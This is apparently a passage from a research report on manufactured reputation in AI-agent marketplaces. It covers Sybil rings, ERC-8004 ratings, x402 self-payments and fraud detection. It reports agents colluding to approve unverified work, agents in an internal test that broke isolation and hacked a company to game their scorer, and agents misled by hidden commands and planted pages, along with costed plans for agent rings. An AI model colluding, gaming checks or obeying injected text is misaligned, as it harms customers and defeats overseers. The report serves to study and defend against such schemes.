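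The limit also applies only at a given moment and doesn't cap losses over time. If R's agent doesn't notice that a translation is bad before the deadline passes, the program counts the result as neutral and restores the capacity, so B can cheat again. A longer deadline would give R more time but keep honest capacity locked up for longer. A malicious buyer can also lock it up deliberately by leaving payments unresolved until the deadline and then reserving the same arrows again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge these problems and leave them open. They also note that an attacker's real costs may be lower than its recorded payments, because a seller might refund the money privately while the capacity remains.

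Honest people may not behave as the model requires either. When M reports positively on A, M opens a path through which A can cheat R, and if A does, R's trust in M also shrinks. M could avoid this by giving everyone a neutral report. But a positive report makes M's next payment to A cheaper and easier, which may be reason enough to give one. Variant 2 of Drop-Edge, where recommenders are also penalized for their recommendations, has the same problem, which needs testing with real users.

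A ring can still do honest work before it steals. B, who sorted lists for a hundred strangers at $2 each before stealing $5,000, would earn a hundred arrows worth $2 each. With no other links, B could never put more than $200 of honest people's money at risk at once, and if a payment may use at most eight paths, no victim could lose more than $16 in one payment. This is much better than an average rating, which sets no limit on what B can ask for. But the limit rises with every honest job, so a seller who handles $5,000 of honest work can eventually steal up to $5,000.

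Rings can also recruit people whom others already trust. The workers who placed false orders on Taobao, and the Amazon customers who took refunds for five-star reviews, were real people who presumably also dealt honestly with other sellers. In the model, such a person belongs to the ring, so the cut has to run through the arrows from honest people to that person, which may be numerous and large. The theorem still holds, but if a few dollars can recruit an ordinary customer, the capacity leading into the ring may be most of the capacity in the market.

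A rule that scores accounts from their records must give an honest newcomer the same score as an account the ring has just invented, because neither has dealt with anyone. If that score is enough to win a job, the ring can get it for every account it invents. If it isn't, the newcomer can't get started. AgentValve lets a new seller buy a first arrow from a trust root for a non-refundable fee equal to the arrow's capacity, so both the ring and honest newcomers have to pay for each dollar of trust they buy.

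## How much of the reputation recorded for AI agents today is manufactured?

The public registries that now hold AI agents' reputations use none of the Sybil-resistant scoring rules. They follow ERC-8004, a standard that Marco De Rossi and three co-authors proposed in 2025 for Ethereum and compatible blockchains. The only score they offer is a plain average of whichever ratings the reader selects. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted*, examined every rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Hardly any came with evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent, and most came from accounts funded from the same source as other reviewers' accounts. It is much harder to tell how many of the ratings were meant to deceive.

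### How ERC-8004 works

The registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and about four days later on BNB Smart Chain and Base, where fees are lower. Each chain has an identity registry and a reputation registry. The standard also describes a validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues found none operating on these chains.

To register an agent, its owner creates a numbered token in the identity registry. The token can point to a file with the agent's name, a description and the web addresses of its services, though the owner may leave the pointer empty. The owner can transfer the token like any other NFT, and can name a wallet to receive the agent's payments.

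Suppose D has hired agent C to translate a contract and wants to rate the work. D's software sends the reputation registry a transaction that contains:

- C's number;
- a value, such as 95;
- up to two tags, such as "quality" or "uptime", that state what the value measures;
- if D likes, a link to a file with further details, which may include a reference to a payment.

The registry checks only that D is neither C's owner nor an operator the owner has authorised, and then stores the rating. D doesn't need to have hired C, registered or deposited any money. D can later revoke the rating, which marks it as withdrawn but doesn't delete it, and anyone can attach a reply.

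The ban on rating one's own agent applies only to particular addresses, so an owner can open a new account, send it a few cents for the transaction fee and rate the agent from there.

An early draft of the standard on Ethereum's website warns that an average of all reviewers' ratings is open to Sybil attacks, and predicts that others will build systems to judge the reviewers. The registry's averaging function therefore requires the reader to list the reviewers whose ratings should count. A reader who knows none of the reviewers has no good way to draw up that list, and Xiong and colleagues found that the expected systems did not yet exist. The draft also leaves payments, and any penalties for dishonest validators, to others.

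The draft was stricter in two ways than the registries that went live. It limited scores to between 0 and 100, and it required an agent to sign an authorisation before a client could rate it. The signature would have kept strangers from attacking an agent with bad ratings, but it wouldn't have hindered a ring, because its members would authorise each other. An agent could also have refused to sign for a customer it expected to disappoint. Dropping the limit on scores did more damage than dropping the signature, because a single rating can now outweigh any number of others.

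### What the registries contained in May 2026

In the table, a "flagged" reviewer is one whose account shares a first funder with another reviewer's, directly or through a chain of accounts.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
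| Ratings with no evidence of a dealing | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings by flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings from anyone else | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registered agents appear to be placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service. About 49,000 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain, shared one description, which calls each a trading agent "with on-chain reputation". Reviewers rated placeholders too. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no file, so a customer could not have learned from the registry what they did or how to hire them.

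Xiong and colleagues counted a rating as having evidence if its attached file mentioned a payment or a specific task. Some reviewers may have had evidence but not attached it, so the researchers also checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever made the kind of payment that agents make through x402, a payment protocol for software. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. They may have paid a different agent from the one they rated, so at most about one in twenty ratings on Base came from an account that had paid the rated agent through x402.

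The other nineteen may still be true. A customer may have paid from a different account or used a free service. Many entries also don't claim that the reviewer dealt with the agent. For example, the standard allows people to record whether an agent's server responds, and common tags on Base include "contractrisk" and "counterparty". A program can assess these without hiring the agent. The resulting entry may be accurate, but a reader who mistakes it for a satisfied customer's review will be misled.

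Averages over such entries mean very little. On Base, 2,946 entries with the tag "trade" all have the value 0, and 957 with the tag "miner-vouch" all have the value 1. Another 730 give an agent's revenue, apparently in dollars, with values up to about 5,000. Averaging within a single tag doesn't always help, because reviewers on Ethereum used "review" both for marks out of 5 and for marks out of 100.

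### What it costs to change a score

Suppose an agent has n = 20 ratings with a mean of m = 70, and its owner wants to raise the mean to a target of t = 90. Xiong and colleagues give the value that a single new rating needs:

v = (n + 1)t − nm = 21 × 90 − 20 × 70 = 490

The registry accepts values of up to 10^38, so one rating of 490 is enough. The same formula gives the rating needed to lower a mean. The agent with the most ratings in the data had 1,552, with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its mean to zero.

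A careful reader would treat every value above 100 as 100. The owner then needs k ratings of 100, where

k = n(t − m) ÷ (100 − t) = 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40

A fractional result has to be rounded up. At the median fees, 40 ratings cost about $0.11 on Base, $0.17 on BNB Smart Chain and $2.20 on Ethereum. Most agents have far fewer than twenty ratings, so they are even cheaper to promote. Among agents whose ratings seem to use a scale from 0 to 100, the median agent on each chain needs one more top rating to reach 90.

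Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, and limiting how much each reviewer can contribute. A median makes the single rating of 490 useless, but against someone with many accounts it can be weaker than a mean of capped values. Twenty-one top ratings outnumber the agent's twenty honest ones and raise the median to 100. Submitting them costs about six cents on Base, plus the cost of funding the accounts. The limit per reviewer only forces the owner to use 21 accounts instead of one.

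There is little evidence yet of what the owner would gain. Among agents on Base to which Xiong and colleagues could attribute any x402 payments, the median had received $0.70. They point out that this is 259 times the cost of a rating, but the ratio is large mainly because a rating costs less than a cent. The $0.70 is also past income, and nobody has measured how much more an agent would earn with a better score. The study does not establish whether any manipulation caused a customer to lose money.

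### Does a shared first funder mean a shared owner?

A new blockchain account usually can't file a rating until somebody sends it money for the fee. Xiong and colleagues looked up who sent each reviewer's account its first coins. If one account sent a second its first coins, and the second did the same for a third, they placed all three in one funding tree. They then joined trees that used the same addresses on different chains. They left out first funders that were smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain.

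In their abstract, Xiong and colleagues describe the flagged reviewers as showing "coordinated Sybil behavior", but their method supports a weaker claim. As with suspected wash trades, the common source of funds may be an exchange that pays thousands of strangers. Exchanges pay from ordinary accounts, so the method flags honest reviewers who happened to use the same exchange. They describe no step that removes exchanges and don't estimate how many reviewers they flagged wrongly. When they explain the method, they call the groups "candidate" campaigns, as do Zhang and colleagues, who cite the figures in their paper on AgentValve.

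Companies that run wallets for their customers cause the same problem. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of agent payments, points out that they normally fund all their customers' agents from one treasury. On a ledger, this looks just like a wash trader funding a fleet of accounts. Platforms are active in the ERC-8004 registries. An account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. If a platform also sends its users a little money for fees, the method will flag all those users.

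Three groups that Xiong and colleagues examined more closely give better evidence of common control, though not always of fraud.

On Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same first funder wrote 90 ratings of only three agents, and 89% of these ratings were 100. The figures imply that each of the nine rated all three agents, an average of more than three times each. This looks like a ring promoting the three agents, because customers who merely used the same exchange would be unlikely to do that.

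On BNB Smart Chain, twenty reviewers in one group wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all the ratings on that chain. A single party probably ran the accounts, since they filed 6,295 ratings on their busiest day. The party's purpose is less clear, because nearly three quarters of their ratings were exactly 70, an odd score for promoting an agent. An automated rating service or a long-running test could have produced the same ratings.

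On Base, 80 accounts each gave a top rating to ten agents, and only one of the accounts was ever active again. Fifty-six of them had followed the same sequence of eight other transactions and then ten ratings, which strongly suggests that the reviewers were automated. The shared-funder method misses these accounts because they received their first money through a smart contract. It also flags some accounts that may be independent.

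The effect on scores also differs between the chains. For agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, Xiong and colleagues calculated each agent's score with and without the flagged ratings. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings raised the score by a median of 11.0 points overall and 15.9 points for agents with a valid file and a listed service, which are the ones a customer might choose. One would expect this if owners were inflating their agents' reputations.

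On the other two chains, the flagged ratings lowered scores, by a median of 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base, where the mean fall was 5.2. The more ordinary explanation is that reviewers used the scale differently, although some may have been attacking rivals. A group that gives almost everyone 70 lowers the average of an agent that others rate at 95, and an entry of 1 that means "yes" lowers any average out of 100. Flagged reviewers on Base also rated every kind of agent, including 98.5% of the rated agents that had no file. An owner promoting a particular agent would have no reason to do this, although someone who wanted a set of accounts to look busy might. The score comparisons cover only 154 agents on BNB Smart Chain and 2,677 on Base, because most of the agents there had no unflagged ratings.

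On Base, Xiong and colleagues flagged 92.6% of the ratings that cite a payment, the same share as of ratings with no evidence. They conclude that a claimed payment means little unless someone checks it. But 668 of the 669 ratings that cite the code of an x402 payment refer to real payments into the escrow account of one marketplace, the Agent Commerce Protocol. The flag would catch genuine buyers if the marketplace or a wallet company had sent them their first coins, and it would also catch a party that had staged the purchases. The payments don't identify the jobs they were for, so they can't show whether the buyers were genuine.

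About 92% of the ratings on the three chains came from flagged reviewers. The flag catches some innocent reviewers and misses some automated ones, and some automated ratings may be accurate, so 92% is a poor estimate of the fraudulent share. But with so many ratings from flagged reviewers, readers can't assume that each one is the view of a different, independent customer.

### Other counts on Ethereum

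Two other studies reach a similar conclusion without tracing funds. In *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026) analysed the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum up to 9 April, using data from Liu (2026), *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*. They found 980 ratings of 628 agents. A single account wrote 645 of them (65.8%), and five accounts wrote 92.4%. Only 18 agents had ratings from more than one reviewer.

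Mafrur and Khusumanegara suggest that the busiest reviewers may be testers, developers or platforms with their own feedback process. This is plausible, because someone faking hundreds of satisfied customers would be unlikely to write 645 ratings from one account. The absence of a flag in Xiong and colleagues' data is therefore weak evidence that a rating is genuine. On Ethereum, only about 164 reviewers were unflagged, yet they wrote most of the ratings.

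*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network*, a post by OB-David on Ethereum's research forum, covers a slightly later period, up to 9 June. It found that 95% of the agents had never received a rating. Of the roughly 1,650 that had, 89% had just one reviewer, and only 35 had more than four. Registered agents rarely rated one another. In the discussion below the post, OB-David and others point out that agents may deal with each other without leaving a trace on the blockchain, and that Ethereum's high fees discourage people from filing ratings there. Both points could explain why ratings are scarce, but they don't make the existing ones more informative. Base, which has low fees and far more ratings, has the largest share of flagged reviewers.

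### Payments between agents

A list of past payments can also serve as a reputation. x402scan, a website that tracks x402 payments, ranks services by the number of payments they have completed. In an x402 purchase, a program requests something from a server, the server replies with a price, and the program signs an authorisation to pay it, usually in USDC, a digital dollar. A company called a facilitator then submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the fee. If the facilitator doesn't pass that fee on, a seller can climb the ranking for free by paying itself as often as it likes.

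Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million in total, on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. They sorted the payments by what can be proved about them from the ledger.

| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: an account pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group of accounts | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: buyer and seller belong to the same linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
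| Unattributed: Ling and colleagues could not link the buyer to the seller | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three accounts made nearly all of the self-payments, about 27 million, during November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of one another. In the largest internal group, 337 accounts made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which sent 98% of the money back to the account that had funded the buyers. These payments cost the funder about $6,900 in total, or about $0.0002 each.

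This evidence is stronger than the evidence about ratings, because Ling and colleagues required more than a common funder to call a payment fictitious. A wallet company has a good reason to fund many buyers from one treasury, but an independent seller has no reason to send its income back to that treasury. They also treated exchanges as boundaries, so that two customers aren't grouped together just because they use the same exchange. Nobody can apply the same test to ERC-8004 ratings, because a rating moves no money to trace.

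Ling and colleagues do not call the internal payments manufactured, because a company might use them to track work it really does for customers. The payments would then be more like entries in the company's own books than sales to strangers. Their estimate of independent trade therefore ranges from $188,000, the amount unlinked buyers paid to services in Coinbase's x402 catalogue, to $20.3 million, the amount that was not provably fictitious.

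In *Who's Actually Paying*, written for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) started with $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. He removed self-payments, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million of that (0.6% to 7.5%) seemed to come from AI agents rather than simpler programs. Even the upper figure may be too low, because Hodge assumed that agents pay varying prices, so his test would miss an agent that keeps buying the same service at the same price.

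The data company Artemis classified an average of 64% of x402 transactions as "gamed" between 9 November 2025 and 7 February 2026, with a one-day peak of 90%, according to Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon real or gamed*. Vaughn, writing for Forkast, gives Artemis's estimate as about half. Artemis keeps its method secret so that projects can't design their payments to escape it, but this also means outsiders can't check its figures. The card company Visa's *Agentic Payments* uses Artemis's data with known wash trades and test payments removed.

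Fees also seem to have reduced the number of payments. On 1 January 2026, the largest facilitator started charging for each payment, and the daily number on Base began its largest lasting fall. But some of the biggest groups were winding down in the same weeks, and Ling and colleagues don't try to separate the two causes.

### Proposed changes to the standard

Xiong and colleagues reported their findings to the Ethereum team behind ERC-8004 and made six recommendations for its next revision:

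1. Define a test of whether an agent is live, and hide agents that fail it.
2. Give each tag a fixed unit and range.
3. Replace the plain mean with a score that a few ratings can't dominate.
4. Require every rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify, or at least mark the ratings that don't.
5. Make influence over a score more expensive as the value at stake rises.
6. Group reviewers by first funder or by a verified identity, and limit the influence of each group.

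The first two should be fairly uncontroversial. A test for live agents would hide the 11,800 rated agents on Base that have no file, and a fixed range would rule out a rating of 490. The sixth would turn the shared-funder method into a rule, with all its errors. Honest customers of one exchange would share a single allowance, while a ring could draw its starting money from several exchanges. The three accounts behind the self-payments on x402 had received their first coins from two exchanges, Binance and Gate.

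All six remain proposals for a future revision, though some developers have made their own repairs. Nuwa, a project that runs a modified version of the registry, limits values to between 0 and 100. Helixa, a reputation service on Base, ignores the registry's average and calculates its own score. These repairs benefit only the people who use those services. Meanwhile, the number of registered agents continues to grow. Zhang and colleagues put the number at more than 550,000 across blockchain-based markets by October 2026, over three times as many as Xiong and colleagues had counted in May on the three chains they studied.

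## What changes when AI agents both write and read the record?

A short script can run a crude ring by filing the same ratings from eighty accounts or sending millions of payments to one address. Public blockchains already contain examples of both. An agent built on a language model can also do the job being rated, write a different review each time, and act as the customer who later reads the reviews.

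### What an owner saves by using agents

The people who sold fake orders and reviews wanted money or free goods, and they could cheat one another or reveal the scheme. An owner who runs every AI agent in a ring avoids most of these problems but still has to pay some of the costs.

| Limit on the ring | Hired people | Agents with one owner |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 28 to 38 cents commission per order on Taobao | No wages, only computing |
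| Patience | Members want payment soon | Waiting costs almost nothing |
| Quarrels | Members may cheat one another, so brokers hold deposits | Members have no separate interests to quarrel over |
| Leaks | Every recruit knows about the scheme | The plan is in the owner's files, and perhaps the model provider's |
| Fees and deposits | Due on each entry or account | The same |
| Traces of common control | Few, since members are separate people | Shared funding, software and timing |

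Suppose the owner of A and B adds 198 more agents. Every day for 90 days, each agent orders one small job from another agent in the group, pays for it and rates it. The log gains 18,000 entries. The 200 agents form 19,900 possible pairs, so no two need to deal with each other twice, and a search for accounts that repeatedly praise each other finds nothing. The owner can give each agent its own trade, prices and working hours, along with a few mediocre ratings to make the record look natural.

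The computing for this need not cost much. In November 2026, a practitioner ran nine AI models through 6,156 simulated shopping trips for $69.97 in model fees, or about 1.1 cents a trip, in a test that Search Engine Journal republished from the site No Hacks. If the computing for each staged job costs the same, and each rating costs the median 0.27 cents on Base, the 18,000 entries cost about $250. The payments for the jobs go back to the owner, less any transfer fees. Commissions for as many orders on Taobao would have cost $5,000 to $6,800. The $250 is a rough estimate because translating a contract takes more computing than choosing among ten listings.

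A marketplace deposit of $10 per account would force the owner to tie up $2,000, eight times the cost of everything else. The owner would also have to get money to 200 accounts without linking them, and shared funding already links most of the reviewers in the ERC-8004 registries. Hired strangers are harder to link, since each has their own bank account, computer and habits. The 200 agents would also have dealt almost entirely with one another, so their scores would still be very low if the calculation started from a reader outside the ring.

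Agents can already make small, genuine deals with each other. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, they traded people's real goods in a Slack channel and closed the deals without going back to the goods' owners for approval. The idea that agents could keep 200 convincing histories going for three months is a projection, because none of the experiments below attempted anything similar.

### Agents told to collude

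The simplest reason for agents to collude is that their owner tells them to. *Lying with Truths* (2026) simulated colluding agents that tried to give other agents false beliefs, using material from real rumours. Across 14 model families, success rates reached 74.4% against proprietary models and 70.6% against open-weight models. The false beliefs then spread to agents acting as judges, deceiving them more than 60% of the time. Models specialised in reasoning were easier to mislead.

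These agents spread rumours and did not build up records of past work. The result is still relevant to a ring, because a group that can persuade a reader to believe a false story may not need many false entries.

### Agents that drift into approving each other

Agents can also start to approve each other's work without being told to. Most of the evidence comes from a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang designed in 2026. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each complete a task and then judge the other's work. They may accept it only after reading the other's complete work log, which runs to thousands of characters. The agents can exchange only about a thousand characters, so the only verdict the rule permits is "reject". After each round, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the true quality of the work, and each writes private notes for the next round.

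In *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), agents came to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs across ten models. The paper attributes this to the reward. A verdict earns 10 points if it matches the quality of the work, and the work is correct 87% of the time. Accepting work without the log therefore earns 8.7 points on average, while rejecting it, as the rule requires, earns 1.3. The agents learn this from the feedback. In the original runs with the model Qwen3.6, 98 of 100 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first broke it.

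A penalty for accepting bad work seems the obvious remedy, but Luo and colleagues show that it has to be very large. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, with a further penalty of λ for accepting bad work. If the work is good with probability p, the average rewards are:

- accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)
- reject: (1 − p) − p

Accepting brings a higher reward unless the penalty λ is greater than (4p − 2) ÷ (1 − p). That threshold is about 11 at p = 0.87 and 196 at p = 0.99. Where nearly everybody does good work, an agent that praises everyone is nearly always right. A marketplace that rewards reviewers for agreeing with the eventual outcome would create the same incentive.

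Luo and colleagues instead trained a model with a reward that depends on evidence. Accepting without the log always loses a point, rejecting without it leaves the score unchanged, and a correct verdict based on the log gains a point. After fewer than 200 training games, the share of rounds in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, with no detectable change in how well they did their own tasks. The trained model also kept to the rule when paired with an untrained model that did not. This is promising for owners who want honest reviewers, but the owner of a ring has no reason to train agents this way.

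Once two agents are in the habit of accepting each other's work without verifying it, the habit is hard to remove. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) saved the histories of 45 pairs that had formed this habit, 15 for each of three models, and continued each history under different conditions. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted work they had not verified.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
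|---|---|---|---|
| None: the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each unverified acceptance costs 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy. Without the reward, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but its experienced partner still did so in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. With the reward, most pairs were accepting unverified work again within five rounds, including 69 of 90 pairs in which the newcomer was a different model. A marketplace that expels one member of such a pair may therefore only give the other a new partner to collude with. These rates may be lower for agents in general, because Cahyono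 selected pairs that had started colluding within ten rounds.

The "collusion" in these experiments is mild. Most of the work was good, so most of the approvals were true, and agents could follow the rule only by rejecting everything. When Cahyono let the full logs through and planted faults in Bob's work, agents that had been approving everything accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The experiments show that agents stop insisting on evidence, but not that they will knowingly praise bad work, as the members of a ring do.

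The two agents also weren't working for rival owners. In Luo and colleagues' version, they received the same total reward, so they had good reason to help each other. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to a market because it offers agents competing in two games secret tools that give an unfair advantage. *Colosseum* (2026) gave two agents in a cooperative task a private channel without telling them to collude. The channel alone changed how well the pair did relative to the others, and Cahyono summarises the finding as coalitions gaining at the team's expense.

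A real incident went much further in July 2026, when OpenAI was running agents in an internal cybersecurity test that should have kept them apart. As Luo and colleagues recount, the agents used a package repository to exchange messages and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent investigation found that they were trying to make the test's scorer pass tasks that could not be solved. Nobody had told them to do this. The agents all belonged to one operator and colluded against that operator's own check, so an owner cannot assume that its agents will follow the plan.

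These experiments suggest that two agents that deal with each other repeatedly may inflate each other's ratings, even if neither owner planned it. None of the experiments tested reputation, though, because no agent had a public score to build up and no stranger relied on the verdicts.

### Copies that act alike without communicating

Two agents may also act alike because they are the same model. Cahyono cites a 2026 study by Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues in which models from the same family more often settled on the same choice when they could not communicate. Simpler pricing programs have also learned to keep prices high without exchanging messages.

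Ratings from agents with different owners aren't necessarily independent. Suppose twenty customers each send an agent to judge B's translation, and each agent has a 10% chance of mistaking a bad translation for a good one. If the errors are independent, the chance that more than half of the agents make the mistake is less than one in a million. If all twenty are copies of one model with the same blind spot, that chance could be as high as one in ten, and the twenty ratings would provide little more evidence than one.

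All of these entries would be genuine, and tracing who funded the accounts would reveal no ring because none exists. Nobody has yet measured how strongly the ratings of such copies agree, so the size of the problem is unknown. A marketplace could reduce it by recording which model produced each rating, but it would need a way to check that claim.

### Do agents fall for manufactured records?

A large test from October 2025 had fairly reassuring results, at least for the better models. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, where agents bought meals and building work from businesses that other agents represented. Some business descriptions made false claims. One cited a Michelin listing the business didn't have, and another claimed 50,000 satisfied customers and quoted an invented review. Other descriptions contained hidden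 commands telling the customer's agent to choose that business.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these tricks, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable. The hidden commands often diverted all their payments to the cheating business, and the fake credentials and reviews also worked on the small models.

The sellers made these false claims in their own advertising, which a sensible reader discounts. A separate record of ratings looks more independent, so the result may not apply to it. The market was also static, so no business built up a history.

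Bansal and colleagues found that the order in which offers arrived influenced agents much more than any fake review did. Agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. In such a market, a dishonest seller would gain more by responding faster than by buying a better reputation.

The shopping test of November 2026 used newer models and put the false record in the rating. On each trip, a model searched ten invented listings for a Christmas present and bought one. On 3,240 of the trips, one listing was an obvious fake. It claimed tens of thousands of reviews and an average of 5.0 stars, but cost 20% to 25% of what the other sellers charged. One scented candle, for example, had 39,000 reviews and cost $6, while the others cost $24 to $40.

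The models bought the fake 37% of the time. Claude Opus never bought it in 360 trips, while the top models from Google and OpenAI bought it in 16% and 22% of trips, respectively. The six cheaper models bought it in 39% to 60% of trips. Customers who asked for the best value got the fake 53% of the time, compared with 19% for customers who stated no preference. Putting the fake first in the list raised how often the models bought it to 65%, from 34% in other positions.

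The models' doubts did little to protect the customer. On 315 trips, the models wrote that a deal looked suspicious, but they still bought the fake on 137 of them. They could have checked with the customer first, but they asked only ten questions across the 315 trips, all about the size of the slippers.

This is one practitioner's study, though he published every request and answer. Its main weakness is that the fake had both a perfect rating and a very low price, so we can't tell how much the false reviews contributed to the 37%. In a second set of trips without the fake, a listing with 4.9 stars got 78% of purchases, far more than one with a genuinely lower price. But the listings differed in only one respect each, and a small difference in rating counts for more when there is little else to compare. The test also didn't cover subtler fakes, and a ring that gave itself 4.8 stars and charged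 a normal price might well have deceived Claude Opus too.

### Planted pages

A careful agent might look for evidence outside the listing, but a ring can plant that evidence too. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented hazards. A seller adds a true statement to a listing, such as "Does not contain blizyester". The agent searches for blizyester, which doesn't exist, and finds pages, planted by the seller, that link it to dementia. The agent then judges competing products less favorably if they don't promise to be free of it.

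The researchers, at the Swiss university EPFL and at Harvard, asked eight commercial models to rank real listings for beauty products, supplements, jobs and rented homes, seven at a time. They measured how often the doctored item reached the top two. When they put the planted text before the listings, as if the user had supplied it, the item rose for almost every model and category. The effect was weaker when the text arrived as a search result. GPT-5.4 and the Grok models then ranked the item about the same as before or lower, while the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro still moved it up in most categories.

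The Claude models were also among the most likely to search for the unfamiliar word, which made them more vulnerable in this case. The statement in the listing had almost no effect on its own.

When asked directly, most of the models identified the invented hazards as fake almost perfectly. While ranking, though, Claude Opus 4.8 flagged the text as manipulation in at most 10% of cases, and in one case it called the text fabricated but promoted the item anyway. As in the shopping test, noticing a problem didn't reliably change the decision.

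Telling agents to distrust everything unfamiliar would not solve this, because they would reject real new terms along with invented ones, just as a strict scoring rule shuts out honest new sellers along with invented accounts. Davidson and colleagues asked the models to rate how real various terms were, and compared the ratings of invented terms with those of real terms that had appeared since February 2026. The models scored only 0.56 to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

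The researchers supplied the search results themselves, so the study did not test whether planted pages would come up in a real search. As Portfolio.hu points out, the jobs were also limited to Android development and the homes to Airbnb listings in Amsterdam. The planted pages described a hazard rather than a seller's past work, but a ring could use the same method to publish false case studies or customer stories about B.

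### Agents compared with human readers

People are poor judges of such records too. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* describes an experiment in which shoppers repeatedly trusted products with bought reviews and suspected honest ones. None of the studies cited here tested people and agents on the same listings, so they don't show that agents are easier to deceive.

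Agents differ from people in that an attacker can test records on them in advance. Davidson and colleagues note that an adversary can simulate an agent's responses almost exactly. At the price of the shopping test, a thousand trial purchases cost about $11, so B's owner could try different records on a popular model and publish the one that most often wins the sale. A record that convinces one human customer may put off the next, but if half of B's customers use the same model, a record that works on that model may work on all of that half.

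An agent could also check far more than a human shopper would. For every account that rated B, it could look up who first funded the account and whom else the account had rated. None of these tests gave the models a log they could examine this way. In the shopping test, the models could only search the listings, ask the customer a question and buy.

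## How well can fabricated entries be detected?

A ring has to fund and run its accounts, write entries among them, and choose each entry's content. These activities leave traces that a marketplace, or an agent with access to the log, can look for. But honest accounts sometimes leave the same traces, so a detector can only mark entries or accounts as suspicious. Its value depends on how often it is wrong and how much a ring would have to spend to evade it.

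### Loops and dense blocks

The closed loops that Victor and Weintraud searched for, in which every account ends with the position it started with, have few innocent explanations but are easy to break. The positions no longer balance if a ring starts or ends a series of trades with a genuine trader, or if a stranger buys in the middle. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (2026), Sirolly, Ma and colleagues at Columbia University ran the loop method on nearly three years of Polymarket trades. It flagged almost none of the trading inside the largest ring they had identified by other means, which contained 109,142 accounts.

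Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, look for density instead. They draw reviewers on one side, products on the other, and a line for every review. Sellers who buy reviews in bulk tend to get them from the same accounts, so the lines bunch together. The algorithm finds the densest bunch in four steps:

1. Start with all reviewers and products. Add up the weights of the lines and divide by the number of reviewers and products.
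2. Remove the reviewer or product whose lines weigh least, and calculate the score again.
3. Repeat until nothing is left.
4. Report the group that had the highest score along the way.

A line to a product with d reviews has the weight 1 ÷ log(d + 5), so popular products count for less. Hooi and colleagues prove that the reported group scores at least half as much as the densest group in the data. They also prove that camouflage, where ring members review famous products to look normal, leaves the group's score unchanged because the extra lines lead out of the group.

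The 200 agents that wrote 18,000 ratings without any two of them dealing twice form an extremely dense block. If each rating has a weight of 1 and each agent is counted once as a reviewer and once as a seller, the block scores 18,000 ÷ 400 = 45. Honest customers who rate three sellers each can't score more than 3. The owner could avoid detection by opening 18,000 more accounts and having each write one rating. The sellers would still have 90 ratings apiece, but the score would drop to about 1, so evading the check would cost the owner as much as the extra accounts do.

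Tests with planted fakes show the same weakness. Hooi and colleagues added 200 false reviewers and 200 fraudulent products to a sample of Amazon reviews. Once each false reviewer had reviewed about eight of these products, FRAUDAR scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of fakes caught with the share of accusations that are correct. In later tests in *BadLink* (2018), every method struggled when each false reviewer wrote only five reviews, and FRAUDAR failed when the ring was no more densely connected than honest users.

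### Links to honest accounts

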